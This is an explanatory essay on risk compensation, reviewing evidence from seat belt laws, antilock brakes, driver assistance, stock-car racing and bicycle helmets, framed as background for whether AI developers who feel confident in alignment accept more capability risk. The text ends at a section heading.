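# Risk compensation and its transfer from road safety and finance to AI development

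## What risk compensation means and how it is measured

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when one feels safer. Traffic researchers have argued about it since the 1930s, and others have since looked for it among athletes, patients and banks. In artificial intelligence, the question is whether a company or state that comes to believe its systems are better aligned will accept more capability risk. Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its developers intend, including when nobody is observing it. Capability risk is the chance of serious harm from building or deploying a more capable system. A developer that trusts its systems more might deploy them sooner or give them more freedom to act, which would offset some of the safety gain. Direct research on whether developers behave this way is recent and mostly theoretical, so the terms and most of the measurements come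 from older fields.

### Terms

James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention specialists in 2000, described risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. For example, a person on a steadier ladder would climb higher. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 passage in which Gibson and Crooks made the same point about cars. They wrote that a driver with better brakes soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin as before. People can also take the extra risk in a different activity. Wilde (2011), in *Safety Incentive Programmes*, advised employers to reward workers for having no accidents rather than for wearing safety glasses, because workers who earn a bonus for one precaution may neglect others.

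Economists explain risk compensation as a trade-off between safety and other things a driver wants, such as speed. A safety device makes driving fast less risky, so the driver speeds up. Sam Peltzman made this explanation famous with his 1975 study of American car regulation. Under this theory, compensating is rational and the driver will probably still end up safer than before, but the theory does not predict how large the response will be.

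Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, argued that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, so that in the long run a safety device changes nothing. His example is a new cigarette that causes half as many deaths as an ordinary one. Smokers whose wish for health has not changed would smoke twice as many. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that *homeostasis* refers to a supposed mechanism in the mind. *Compensation* refers to an observable pattern in which a behaviour that lowers a danger leads to another that raises it. A researcher can therefore establish compensation without showing that anyone has a target level of risk.

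Moral hazard is taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A cyclist with theft insurance leaves the bicycle unlocked outside a shop. The bicycle is no safer than it was, but the insurer pays if it goes and cannot see whether the owner used the lock. (Finance theorists treat a guarantee like this as a put option, a right to hand over a falling asset at a fixed price.)

A selection effect is a difference between protected and unprotected people that existed before the protection, and it involves no change in behaviour. Households on streets with many burglaries buy more burglar alarms, so houses with alarms may have more break-ins even if every alarm works and every owner still locks the door.

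Crowding out happens when other people's safety work replaces one's own. For example, if one flatmate starts testing the smoke alarm every month, the others might stop testing it. Nobody is taking new fire risks, but the total care taken in the flat rises by less than the first flatmate added.

An AI company that deploys a riskier model because the model did well on alignment tests is showing risk compensation. If it deploys the model because the public would bear most of the damage, that is moral hazard. If it shrinks its safety team because a rival publishes good safety research, that is crowding out. A comparison between companies that use an alignment technique and those that don't might reflect only selection, since careful companies are probably the first to adopt it.

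### The offset

The offset is the share of a measure's expected risk reduction that changed behaviour uses up:

offset = 1 − (observed reduction ÷ expected reduction)

Suppose that 100 people a year die in some activity, and that engineers expect a new device to prevent 40 of those deaths if people behave as before. If 75 people still die, the observed reduction is 25. Dividing 25 by 40 gives 0.625, so 37.5% of the expected reduction is offset. If 100 people die, the offset is 100%. If 110 die, the observed reduction is −10, the ratio is −0.25 and the offset is 125%. An offset above 100% is called a backfire, because total risk has risen after a safety improvement. With an offset of 37.5%, the device still prevents 25 deaths a year, so evidence that people compensate does not show that a measure is useless.

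Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, used the same idea with the sign reversed. He wrote the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the expected change, where f is a feedback parameter, so the offset is −f. He sorted 24 traffic changes by f and found cases ranging from changes that backfired to changes that produced larger gains than expected. For most of them, the data were too uncertain to give more than a range for f.

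Evans and a colleague, Herman, measured this offset in an experiment where two private roads crossed. Drivers sat in a stationary car and judged the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the stationary car's acceleration. With full acceleration, drivers accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter than with restricted acceleration. If they had accepted the same gaps, the extra acceleration would have added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin. The shorter gaps therefore offset 74% of the potential gain in safety margin, but the experiment did not measure the effect on crashes.

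Evans's clearest case of backfire is a count of pedestrians struck over five years at 400 painted and 400 unpainted crosswalks. Cars hit 177 people at the painted crosswalks and 31 at the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but the casualty rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans infers that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. The evidence for backfire would be weaker if the city had chosen to paint crossings that were already more dangerous.

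Offsets can also be negative, when one precaution leads people to take others. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe two groups of delivery drivers who met the same safety target. The drivers who had chosen the target themselves also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more, which Garza and her co-authors attribute to the sense of choice.

All this assumes that the protection is real. Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix summarizes, distinguished objective safety from the safety people feel, and argued that traffic becomes more dangerous when felt safety rises faster than objective safety. If a device does nothing, the expected reduction is zero and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. Any risk that people add in response then has no safety benefit to offset it. A developer who became more confident in alignment without good grounds would be in the same position.

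### The dispute over a fixed target

In Wilde's theory, the accident rate is both a result of people's caution and a cause of it. Road users compare the risk they perceive with the level they are willing to accept, their target, and drive more or less carefully to close any gap. Their combined actions determine the year's accidents, which later affect how much risk the survivors perceive. The target depends on what people gain and lose by taking risks, which is why Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, insist that the theory is not about risk-taking for its own sake. On Wilde's account, only lowering the target can permanently reduce the accident rate. He favoured doing this through incentives, such as bonuses for accident-free driving.

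Supporters of risk homeostasis theory often cite Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, and accident rates returned to their old level over about a year. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless) includes the supporters' argument that drivers in countries that switched sides were extra cautious until they found the danger smaller than they had thought. The Swedish case is good evidence that people respond to felt danger, but weak evidence that they aim for a target level of risk. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than driving on the left once people are used to it, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old rate.

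The main objection to Wilde's theory is that road risk is far from constant. Evans noted that deaths per unit of distance were over 800% higher on one class of American rural road than on urban interstate highways, and over 900% higher across all US travel in 1921 than in 1988. The theory concerns risk per hour on the road, so these figures do not test it directly, but Evans argued that no reasonable conversion from distance to time could nearly eliminate gaps that large. Risk also varies within a single trip, because drivers face far more danger at intersections than between them and can do little to even it out.

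In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety questioned whether drivers receive the feedback that the theory requires. A thermostat signals a furnace, but they could find no plausible way for individual drivers to learn that the national injury rate had fallen and that they should now take more risk. Wilde had pointed out that American road deaths per head of population showed no clear trend between 1927 and 1987, although deaths per kilometre fell about ninefold. O'Neill and Williams replied that the rate per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% by the time they wrote.

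A defender of Wilde can always answer that the target level of risk must have fallen too. Adams, in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*, found the theory plausible but conceded that it is untestable because target levels of risk cannot be measured. If homeostasis predicts offsets near 100%, the road data contradict it; otherwise, it predicts nothing in particular. Evans allowed for a more modest version, in which drivers keep some inner feeling of safety constant while the actual risk changes a great deal. Either way, the road evidence does not establish a general law that a gain in alignment must be fully offset, so the size of the offset has to depend on circumstances.

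### Hedlund's four conditions

Hedlund tried to say which circumstances matter, and Vrolix sets out his four conditions with a rule of thumb for each.

People do not compensate for a safety change they have not noticed, and Evans knew of no invisible safety change that had produced a measurable response. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* contrasts better brakes, which encourage people to drive faster, with shatterproof windscreens, which do not.

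The safety measure also has to affect the person, by changing either how the task feels to perform or how safe they feel. O'Neill and Williams make a related distinction between better brakes and headlights, which change the driving itself and give the driver immediate feedback, and signposts that break away on impact, which make crashes less harmful but don't change ordinary driving.

The person also needs a motive for taking extra risk. For a driver in a hurry, the motive is saving time. Evans thought that economists exaggerated how often this motive applies, and mentioned a study in Kuwait in which 30% of car occupants were driving around only to keep cool in the air conditioning, so they had little reason to arrive sooner.

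Finally, the person must have control over the behaviour. Drivers have plenty of control because police enforce most traffic laws loosely, while train passengers have none. Bjoernskau, in *Hypotheses on risk compensation*, likewise argues that people need both a motive and a way to act on it.

Elvik, another traffic researcher Vrolix reviews, adds that people are more likely to respond when they were already adapting to the hazard. For example, drivers who slowed down for a narrow road will speed up once it is widened.

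The four conditions help guess where compensation is likely, but not how large it will be. An AI developer seems to meet all four, since it sees its own test results, has staff who work with the models, profits from capability and chooses the release date. This is conjecture by analogy, because Hedlund was writing about individuals and unintentional injuries.

### Why measurement is difficult

Many estimates of the offset are based on accident totals, not on observed behaviour. When a device saves fewer lives than engineers predicted, researchers infer that people became less careful. In the worked example, 75 deaths imply an offset of 37.5% only if the device could have prevented 40. If the engineers overestimated its effect and it could have prevented only 25, then nobody changed their behaviour and the offset is zero.

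People also choose their own protection. American drivers with national competition licences from a sports car club had more crashes on ordinary roads than comparable drivers. Their skill may have made them bolder, or, as Evans noted, drivers who already took risks may have been the ones who sought the licence, and they might have crashed even more without the training.

Selection can hide compensation as well as create the appearance of it. Garza and her co-authors cite a finding from early in the COVID-19 pandemic that people who chose to wear masks outdoors also kept a greater distance from others, which they interpret as one safe behaviour encouraging another. But people who choose to wear a mask may already have been more cautious. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people kept less distance when the other person wore a mask, though the compensation was partial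 at best.

Experiments address selection by assigning the protection. Evans and Herman had the same drivers make choices under both settings, so differences between people could not explain the result. But experiments are usually short and seldom include enough accidents to analyse, and people who know they are being watched may behave unusually. Swedish researchers avoided this last problem by secretly measuring speeds on a curve. Cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them, though they kept a larger margin against skidding. However, the drivers had presumably chosen their own tyres, so selection could have affected the comparison.

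A change in the law reaches people who would never have chosen the protection, and it covers enough of them for researchers to count deaths. But other things change at the same time. After one Nigerian state made motorcyclists wear helmets, recorded deaths over two years rose from 5 to 18. The number of registered motorcycles had also grown, but deaths per motorcycle still rose by 171%. Evans doubted that the law had caused the increase, because better record-keeping could have produced the same rise and far larger datasets suggested that helmet laws reduce deaths.

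Surveys are the most direct way to ask whether people feel safer and what they would want to do about it, which are Hedlund's second and third conditions. But surveys are poor at establishing cause, because respondents may not know the reasons for their behavior or may prefer not to admit them. And if protected people report taking more risks, a single survey cannot show whether the protection or the willingness to take risks came first.

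## Drivers: seat belts, airbags, antilock brakes and driver assistance

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require safety equipment in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without this equipment, which means it should have cut deaths by one-sixth. Sam Peltzman argued in his 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that this reduction did not occur.

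### Peltzman's estimate

Peltzman had to estimate how many deaths would have happened without the regulations. He related published death rates to economic, demographic and other factors, then used the resulting equations to predict the death rate for the regulated years as if the regulations did not exist. He recalls in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), that his research assistant compared the prediction with the actual death rate and could find no benefit from the regulations.

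Peltzman's most confident conclusion, as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate." That is an offset of about 100%. His figures over time suggested that regulation saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents, though his comparison across places did not show this pattern. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) makes a milder claim about behaviour, that the evidence is broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking by drivers.

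Peltzman used the term driving intensity for what drivers gain by giving up some safety, such as speed and thrills. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, turns the trade-off into a small model. Let r be the driver's accident risk, from 0 to 1, and let S measure how good the car's safety features are. The intensity available to the driver is

intensity = S × r

so a safer car allows more intensity for the same risk. The driver likes intensity and dislikes risk, and chooses r to maximize

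(1 − r)^c × intensity^d

where c and d say how much the driver cares about avoiding accidents and about intensity. Suppose that c, d and S all equal 1. The driver then maximizes (1 − r) × r, which gives a risk of 0.5 and an intensity of 0.5. (The risks are absurdly high to keep the arithmetic easy.) New equipment now doubles S to 2. An engineer who assumes that the driver will keep intensity at 0.5 expects the risk to fall to 0.25. But the driver now maximizes (1 − r) × 2r, and the best choice of r is still 0.5. Intensity doubles, risk stays where it was and the offset is 100%.

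The result holds for any values of c and d in this model, because the best choice of r is d ÷ (c + d), which does not depend on S. The full offset therefore comes from the formula chosen for the driver's preferences, and a small change to the model makes the offset partial. If traffic or the police keep the driver from going above an intensity of 0.75, the risk in the safer car is 0.375, and half of the expected gain remains. Data are needed to determine which version is closer to the truth.

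### The re-analyses

The data were the weak part of Peltzman's paper. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), which also contains Peltzman's reply, Joksch rebuilt the time-series equations and found them too unstable to predict deaths without regulation. He also objected that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with each other, and that Peltzman had left out important factors. The time-series and cross-sectional results disagreed about important factors. Joksch built a similar trend model for pedestrian deaths to show how easily such models can mislead.

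If the prediction is wrong, the estimated offset will be wrong too. For example, the equations might predict 100 deaths without regulation when there would have been 120. If 100 people die with regulation in place, it appears to have had no effect, although it prevented 20 deaths.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticised both the assumptions and the data, and argued that the evidence did not support Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour. In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), he used a different method, analysing detailed data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 and adjusting for vehicle type and age. He estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years. Regulated cars also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions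 with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more. With a revised model and more data, Robertson (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation*, raised the estimate for the same years to about 45,000 and put the total for 1975 to 1982 at 105,000.

Robertson's method also has a weakness, since people who drive newer, regulated cars may differ from people who drive old ones in ways that vehicle age doesn't capture. But economists who used methods closer to Peltzman's also did not find a full offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model on richer data and found little or no compensation. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in their time series, but the devices' engineering effects appeared to "swamp" it.

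Peltzman now calls the 1975 paper "primitive" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the idea of an offsetting response, and says the debate is about its size in particular cases. The paper seems to raise a good question but give an unreliable answer. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that most of the early studies, including those by critics, could only evaluate driver behaviour indirectly, from death totals.

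### Seat belt laws

Seat belts allow a better test, because American states began requiring them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used yearly data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. New York's law, the first, took effect in December 1984, and by 1997 every state except New Hampshire had one. Observers at intersections had counted how many people wore belts, so Cohen and Einav could relate deaths to belt use as well as to the laws.

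States and years with more seat belt use had more deaths among car occupants per mile travelled, probably because people buckle up where driving is dangerous. A simple comparison therefore makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav dealt with this problem in two steps.

They first compared each state with itself over time, which removed fixed differences between states, such as weather and road conditions. They also removed changes common to the whole country, such as the spread of airbags. The relationship then reversed, and a 1% increase in belt use was now associated with a 0.05% fall in occupant deaths.

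This still did not account for dangers that changed within a state. If crashes become more frequent and people respond by wearing belts, belts will again look less effective than they are. So Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws could explain, a method called instrumental variables. It works if a law affects deaths only through belt use, and if states did not pass laws because deaths were rising. They argued that the timing of the laws depended mostly on legislative agendas, and found no sign that trends in deaths predicted it. With this correction, a 1% increase in belt use reduced occupant deaths by about 0.13%.

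Peltzman's theory predicts that higher belt use will lead to more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's belt cannot protect them, so it can affect them only through the driver's behavior. The simple comparison again showed more deaths where belt use was higher, which probably explains why some earlier researchers found compensation. After both corrections, a 1% increase in belt use was associated with a 0.04% fall in these deaths, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A smaller dataset of accident counts, covering 17 states over six years, also showed no effect.

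The null result does not rule out a modest increase in careless driving, because the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a fall of about 0.28% to a rise of about 0.20%. In one version of the analysis, however, laws in some states that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt (primary enforcement) were associated with an increase of roughly 8% in deaths outside the car. The association disappeared in another version, and Cohen and Einav did not explain it.

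Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced these results and added 22 years of data, up to 2019. Primary enforcement laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%, and most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on people outside the car. The puzzling increase was no longer statistically significant in the longer data. But when the analysis gave populous states more weight, three of four versions showed a rise in deaths outside the car after states upgraded to primary enforcement. The evidence against a large response is good, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

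The belt studies also include a case of a false offset. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. With those numbers, the offset formula gives 46% to 73%. Cohen and Einav instead attributed the gap to an error in the federal figure, because the government had inferred belt use from drivers in fatal crashes and not from observers' counts. Most of the apparent compensation may therefore have come from overestimating how many lives belts would save.

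Some studies did find harm to people outside the car. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) studied an Italian licence system that takes points from drivers for each offence. Accidents fell overall and drivers wore their belts more, but they did not comply more with other rules, and the study found offsetting effects on deaths among non-occupants. Benedettini and Nicita suggest that drivers wore belts to keep points they could then risk losing for offences they found more rewarding. If so, drivers would have had a reason to speed even if belts had not made them feel any safer.

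### Watching drivers with and without belts

Death rates are only indirect evidence of compensation, so researchers have also studied how people drive. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans describes a test-track study in which drivers did not systematically change their speed when they switched between wearing a seat belt and not wearing one. On public roads, drivers who wore belts because the law required it behaved much as researchers estimated non-wearers would have.

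Researchers also watched drivers in Newfoundland before and after police began enforcing a seat belt law, and over the same period in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use in Newfoundland rose from 16% to 77%. The observers recorded drivers' speed, the distance they kept from the car in front, whether they stopped at amber lights and how they turned left across oncoming traffic. Behaviour changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on expressways.

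In a 1994 experiment with both habitual wearers and habitual non-wearers, by contrast, drivers went faster and drove less carefully when belted. Including non-wearers matters because people who have worn a belt for years have had time to adapt to it, and taking it off for an afternoon may not undo that. Non-wearers are also the people a new belt law affects. However, they may not be typical drivers, and someone who puts on a belt because an experimenter asks may pay it more attention than someone who does so every morning.

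Evans combined this with the casualty data and judged that for compulsory belts the offset lay between −20% and 10%. He thought drivers might even become more careful, because fastening a belt could remind them that they might crash. The range is his judgement of the evidence up to 1991, not a calculated confidence interval.

### The Munich taxis

Antilock brakes stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. The car also usually stops in a shorter distance, particularly on wet or slippery roads. Test-track trials confirmed these advantages, and a study of past German crashes predicted that fitting the system to every car would reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

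Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested for risk compensation in Munich taxis with antilock brakes in the early 1980s. They chose antilock brakes because the brakes had done well in trials but were not yet common. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?* describes the hypothesis, taken from Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, that drivers would become less cautious until the brakes' safety benefit was gone.

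The researchers assigned drivers at random to taxis with or without the system, which rules out selection bias. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

The taxis with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and their overall crash rate was no lower and, if anything, slightly higher. Evans attributed the results to a change in the drivers' behaviour, including taking less care on snow and ice than the brakes could justify. Measured by the number of crashes, the offset was therefore about 100%. But the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concluded that the system still reduced total harm, though by less than expected.

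The unchanged crash rate could reflect homeostasis, but drivers may instead have offset only part of the brakes' benefit. Chance variation in a single fleet's records could mask a reduction of 10% to 15%, and that prediction was for severe crashes across Germany, not all crashes involving Munich taxis. Taxi drivers might also respond more than people driving family cars, because they drive all day and have plenty of time to learn what their brakes can do, and because a faster trip is often worth money to them.

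### Antilock brakes and airbags in crash records

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, reviewed crash studies from several years and reported that the net benefits of antilock brakes in ordinary cars had also been much lower than expected. Cars with the system seemed to have more single-vehicle crashes, which almost cancelled out the reduction in other crashes. A 2004 study estimated that antilock brakes reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but increased run-off-road crashes by 35%.

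Single-vehicle crashes may have increased because drivers trusted antilock brakes and drove faster, and NHTSA set up an unobtrusive roadside experiment to look for this. The increase could also have a mechanical cause. A car with locked wheels slides roughly straight ahead even if the driver turns the steering wheel. With antilock brakes the steering still works, so a driver who swerves in panic may avoid the car in front and end up in a ditch, without having taken any extra risk before the emergency. An increase in single-vehicle crashes is therefore weak evidence of compensation without measurements of speed or following distance. Researchers have found some evidence of this kind, observing that drivers kept closer to the vehicle in front when their own car had antilock brakes.

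Selection is also a problem. Evans mentions German insurance data in which cars with antilock brakes had higher crash rates than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy them. The Munich experiment is much stronger evidence because it ruled out this explanation. Selection may work in the opposite direction for motorcycles. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that models with antilock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them. Antilock brakes may be more useful on motorcycles than on cars, but cautious riders may also be more likely to buy them.

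Brakes and tyres wear out, so comparing older and newer cars provides an indirect check on the braking results. Evans and Rothery found that, at two intersections with traffic lights, drivers of newer cars braked harder when they stopped and were more likely to enter the intersection after the light had turned red. Kahane found that a seven-year-old car involved in a crash was about 30% less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. Both results are consistent with people driving more gently when they trust their brakes less, but they could also arise because different people own old cars.

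*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) summarizes two studies that disagree about whether airbags change how people drive. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner (1995) found that people in cars with airbags drove more aggressively and increased the risk of death for others. Harless and Hoffer (2003), with Hoffer again an author, attributed the adverse effect to selection. They concluded that the people who got airbags were already different and found no evidence that airbags had changed how they drove. Selection is plausible because early airbags were a reason to choose one car over another, and people who expect to crash have more reason to want them. Neither study provides a usable estimate of the offset.

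### Stock-car racing

Economists have found clearer evidence of compensation on racetracks. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that drivers in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that accidents became more frequent after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint.

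Racing drivers have an unusually strong motive to take risks. They earn money and position by trying to pass through gaps that a more cautious driver would leave, while a commuter who speeds saves a few minutes and risks a fine. They also compete for the same piece of track, which creates a pressure that there is little of in ordinary traffic. If a new restraint makes everyone else bolder, a driver who keeps the old safety margin will lose places, so even one who would rather not take more risk has a reason to do so.

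Better data may also explain part of the contrast. Researchers can link a racetrack crash to a particular driver and car, whereas most road studies use totals for a whole state. Drivers on public roads might compensate in some of the same ways, but too little to show up in state totals. An increase in crashes also doesn't mean that drivers fully offset the benefit of a head and neck restraint, because the restraint is meant to make crashes less harmful, and total harm can fall even as crashes become more common.

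### Driver assistance

Newer safety systems monitor the road and warn the driver, and some can brake or steer. Vertlib and her co-authors studied three warning systems in Israel: one for drifting out of the lane, one for getting too close to the vehicle ahead and one for nearby pedestrians and cyclists. They matched every speeding ticket that Israeli police issued in 2018 to the country's vehicle records, which covered about 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. Three-quarters of the models had no speeding tickets, so the researchers used a statistical method that treats zeros separately.

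Car models with driver assistance systems received more speeding tickets after the researchers adjusted for the number of cars, distance driven and car category. The coefficients imply about 11% more tickets for models with lane warnings, 12% more for distance warnings and 14% more for pedestrian warnings. The researchers then added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of how prone a model's drivers were to breaking rules. The overall association between the systems and speeding tickets disappeared, but a link remained among models with many parking tickets. The researchers interpreted this to mean that the systems encouraged speeding only in people already prone to violations.

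This evidence is interesting but not very strong. The researchers compared car models rather than drivers, so they could not tell whether anyone drove faster after getting a warning system. Models with the systems may be newer or more powerful, and the analysis did not adjust for engine power. Parking tickets are also a rough measure of character. Popular models get more tickets of every kind because more of them are on the road, and adjusting for the number of cars may not fully remove this effect. The study also measured speeding tickets rather than crashes, so it cannot show how much of the safety benefit drivers offset.

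Vertlib and her co-authors also review other studies, which have conflicting results. Yu and colleagues found no evidence that driver assistance changed how often people braked hard. Jokinen and Kujala found riskier driving in a simulator. Shichrur and colleagues found that older drivers with a collision warning system drove many more hours and longer distances than before. The extra driving is easy to miss as a response to the system, because these drivers might be just as careful per kilometre and still face more danger over a year. It may also be a good thing if the system helped them resume trips they had been afraid to make.

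Yue and colleagues simulated driver assistance under realistic conditions and found that its components could be almost 50% less effective than the ideal estimates, though the systems would still prevent 13% to 30% of crashes. Not all of the shortfall is compensation, because the simulation also accounts for the limits of the technology and the many people who don't buy it or don't use it.

### Compensation and inattention

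A driver who goes faster because the car can brake by itself is compensating in the economist's sense, accepting some extra risk to save time. Drivers may also gradually stop watching the road because the car seems to be monitoring it. This is inattention, which can develop without any decision to take more risk, and they may not notice that the risk has gone up.

Researchers do not always separate inattention from risk compensation. *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, from the Munich project, identified six compensation mechanisms, including overestimating how safe the car was under certain conditions and driving inattentively as a result of feeling safer. LibreTexts counts talking on the phone or searching for a song as ways of driving more intensively. This is defensible when the driver chooses the distraction. Someone who reads a message because the car will keep its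 lane is trading safety for another benefit, as is someone who speeds. It is less defensible when the driver's mind has wandered.

Measurements of speed, following distance and gap choice mostly capture deliberate risk-taking. Detecting inattention requires data on where drivers look and how quickly they react when something goes wrong. Crash totals and the offset both combine risk-taking with inattention, so a single number may hide problems that need different remedies. A fine gives a driver a reason not to speed, but it does little for someone who doesn't realize that their attention has lapsed.

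Mistaken beliefs about the equipment are another problem. McDonald and colleagues surveyed owners of cars with driver assistance and found that they knew little about what the systems could do and relied on them too much. An owner who thinks the car will brake for a pedestrian in every situation may believe the risk is unchanged. Better information might correct that belief, but a driver who understands the system perfectly could still choose to go faster.

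### How large the offsets are

Estimates run from slightly below zero to about 100%, but they are not equally reliable.

| Equipment | Evidence | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| US standards of the 1960s | Peltzman's time series | About 100%, on unstable equations |
| US standards of the 1960s | Garbacz, richer data | Little or none |
| Compulsory seat belts | Evans, judgement from several kinds of study | Between −20% and 10% |
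| Compulsory seat belts | Cohen and Einav, state laws | None detected, but imprecise |
| Antilock brakes, Munich taxis | Random assignment | About 100% of the crash reduction, less of the reduction in harm |
| Antilock brakes, US cars | NHTSA, crash statistics | Almost 100%, cause uncertain |
| Airbags | Two studies that disagree | No reliable figure |
| Warning systems, Israel | Vertlib and colleagues, speeding tickets | Not measured |

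Drivers seem to respond more to equipment they can feel while driving, such as better brakes, than to belts and airbags, which matter only in a crash. This fits O'Neill and Williams's distinction and the earlier results on acceleration and studded tyres, where drivers used up part of the added margin.

Antilock brakes and seat belts are hard to compare because the best evidence on brakes comes from taxi drivers, while the best evidence on belts comes from whole populations. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, noted how little was known about which characteristics of a safety measure lead people to adapt. Racing drivers apparently took more risks after head and neck restraints became compulsory, even though the restraints work only in a crash. The drivers knew what the restraints were for and had a great deal to gain,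 which suggests that a strong enough motive can produce compensation even when the equipment doesn't change how the car drives.

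## Helmets and protective gear in cycling, skiing and contact sports

Like a seat belt, and unlike better brakes, a bicycle helmet makes some crashes less harmful without changing how the vehicle handles. The evidence on drivers therefore suggests that riders will change their behavior little when they wear one. Opponents of helmet laws nevertheless argue that riders who feel protected will take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit.

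Protective gear may lead wearers to take more risks, other people to take more risks around them, and players in contact sports to hit harder. These three claims need separate evidence, because how closely drivers pass helmeted cyclists does not show how the cyclists ride.

Cyclists would have to take much more risk to cancel out the protection a helmet gives. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reviews several meta-analyses, including one by Olivier and Creighton that combined 40 studies of cyclists' injuries. In that meta-analysis, helmet wearers had about half the odds of a head injury and 31% of the odds of a serious one. These studies mostly compare people who had already crashed, so they would miss any extra crashes that helmets caused. If serious head injuries are rare enough among crashes for odds to approximate risks, wearers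 would have to crash about 3.2 times as often (1 ÷ 0.31) to have as many serious head injuries as non-wearers. A smaller increase might be enough if wearers also rode faster, because each crash would be worse, but it would still have to be substantial.

### Cycling speed with and without a helmet

The most direct test is to time the same person with and without a helmet. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, did this with 35 volunteers on a 0.4 km descent in Oslo. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly and felt less safe without one, while the other volunteers showed no difference. Fyhri and Phillips (2013), in *Emotional reactions to cycle helmet use*, found the same pattern among 27 riders, who steered with one hand to make any effect easier to detect. The regular wearers also showed more physical signs of stress without their helmets.

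Both teams took their results as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019) disagreed in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, arguing that slowing down after taking a helmet off does not show that anyone speeds up after putting one on. Their point is logically correct, but the regular wearers did ride faster with a helmet than without one. They may have sped up gradually over years of feeling protected, or they may have slowed down without a helmet because breaking a habit made them uneasy. Nobody had timed them before they took up helmets, so the experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

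Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues tested whether people need time to get used to a helmet before they respond to it. They recruited 31 cyclists who did not routinely wear one and timed them on a 2.4 km descent with and without a helmet. The cyclists then rode a set route in helmets during a break of about two hours and repeated the test. This practice did not make them ride faster with a helmet. Their average speeds with and without one then differed by 0.32 km/h, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 1.5. A large immediate response seems unlikely, but two hours of practice may not have the same effect as years of use.

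### How selection can imitate or hide compensation

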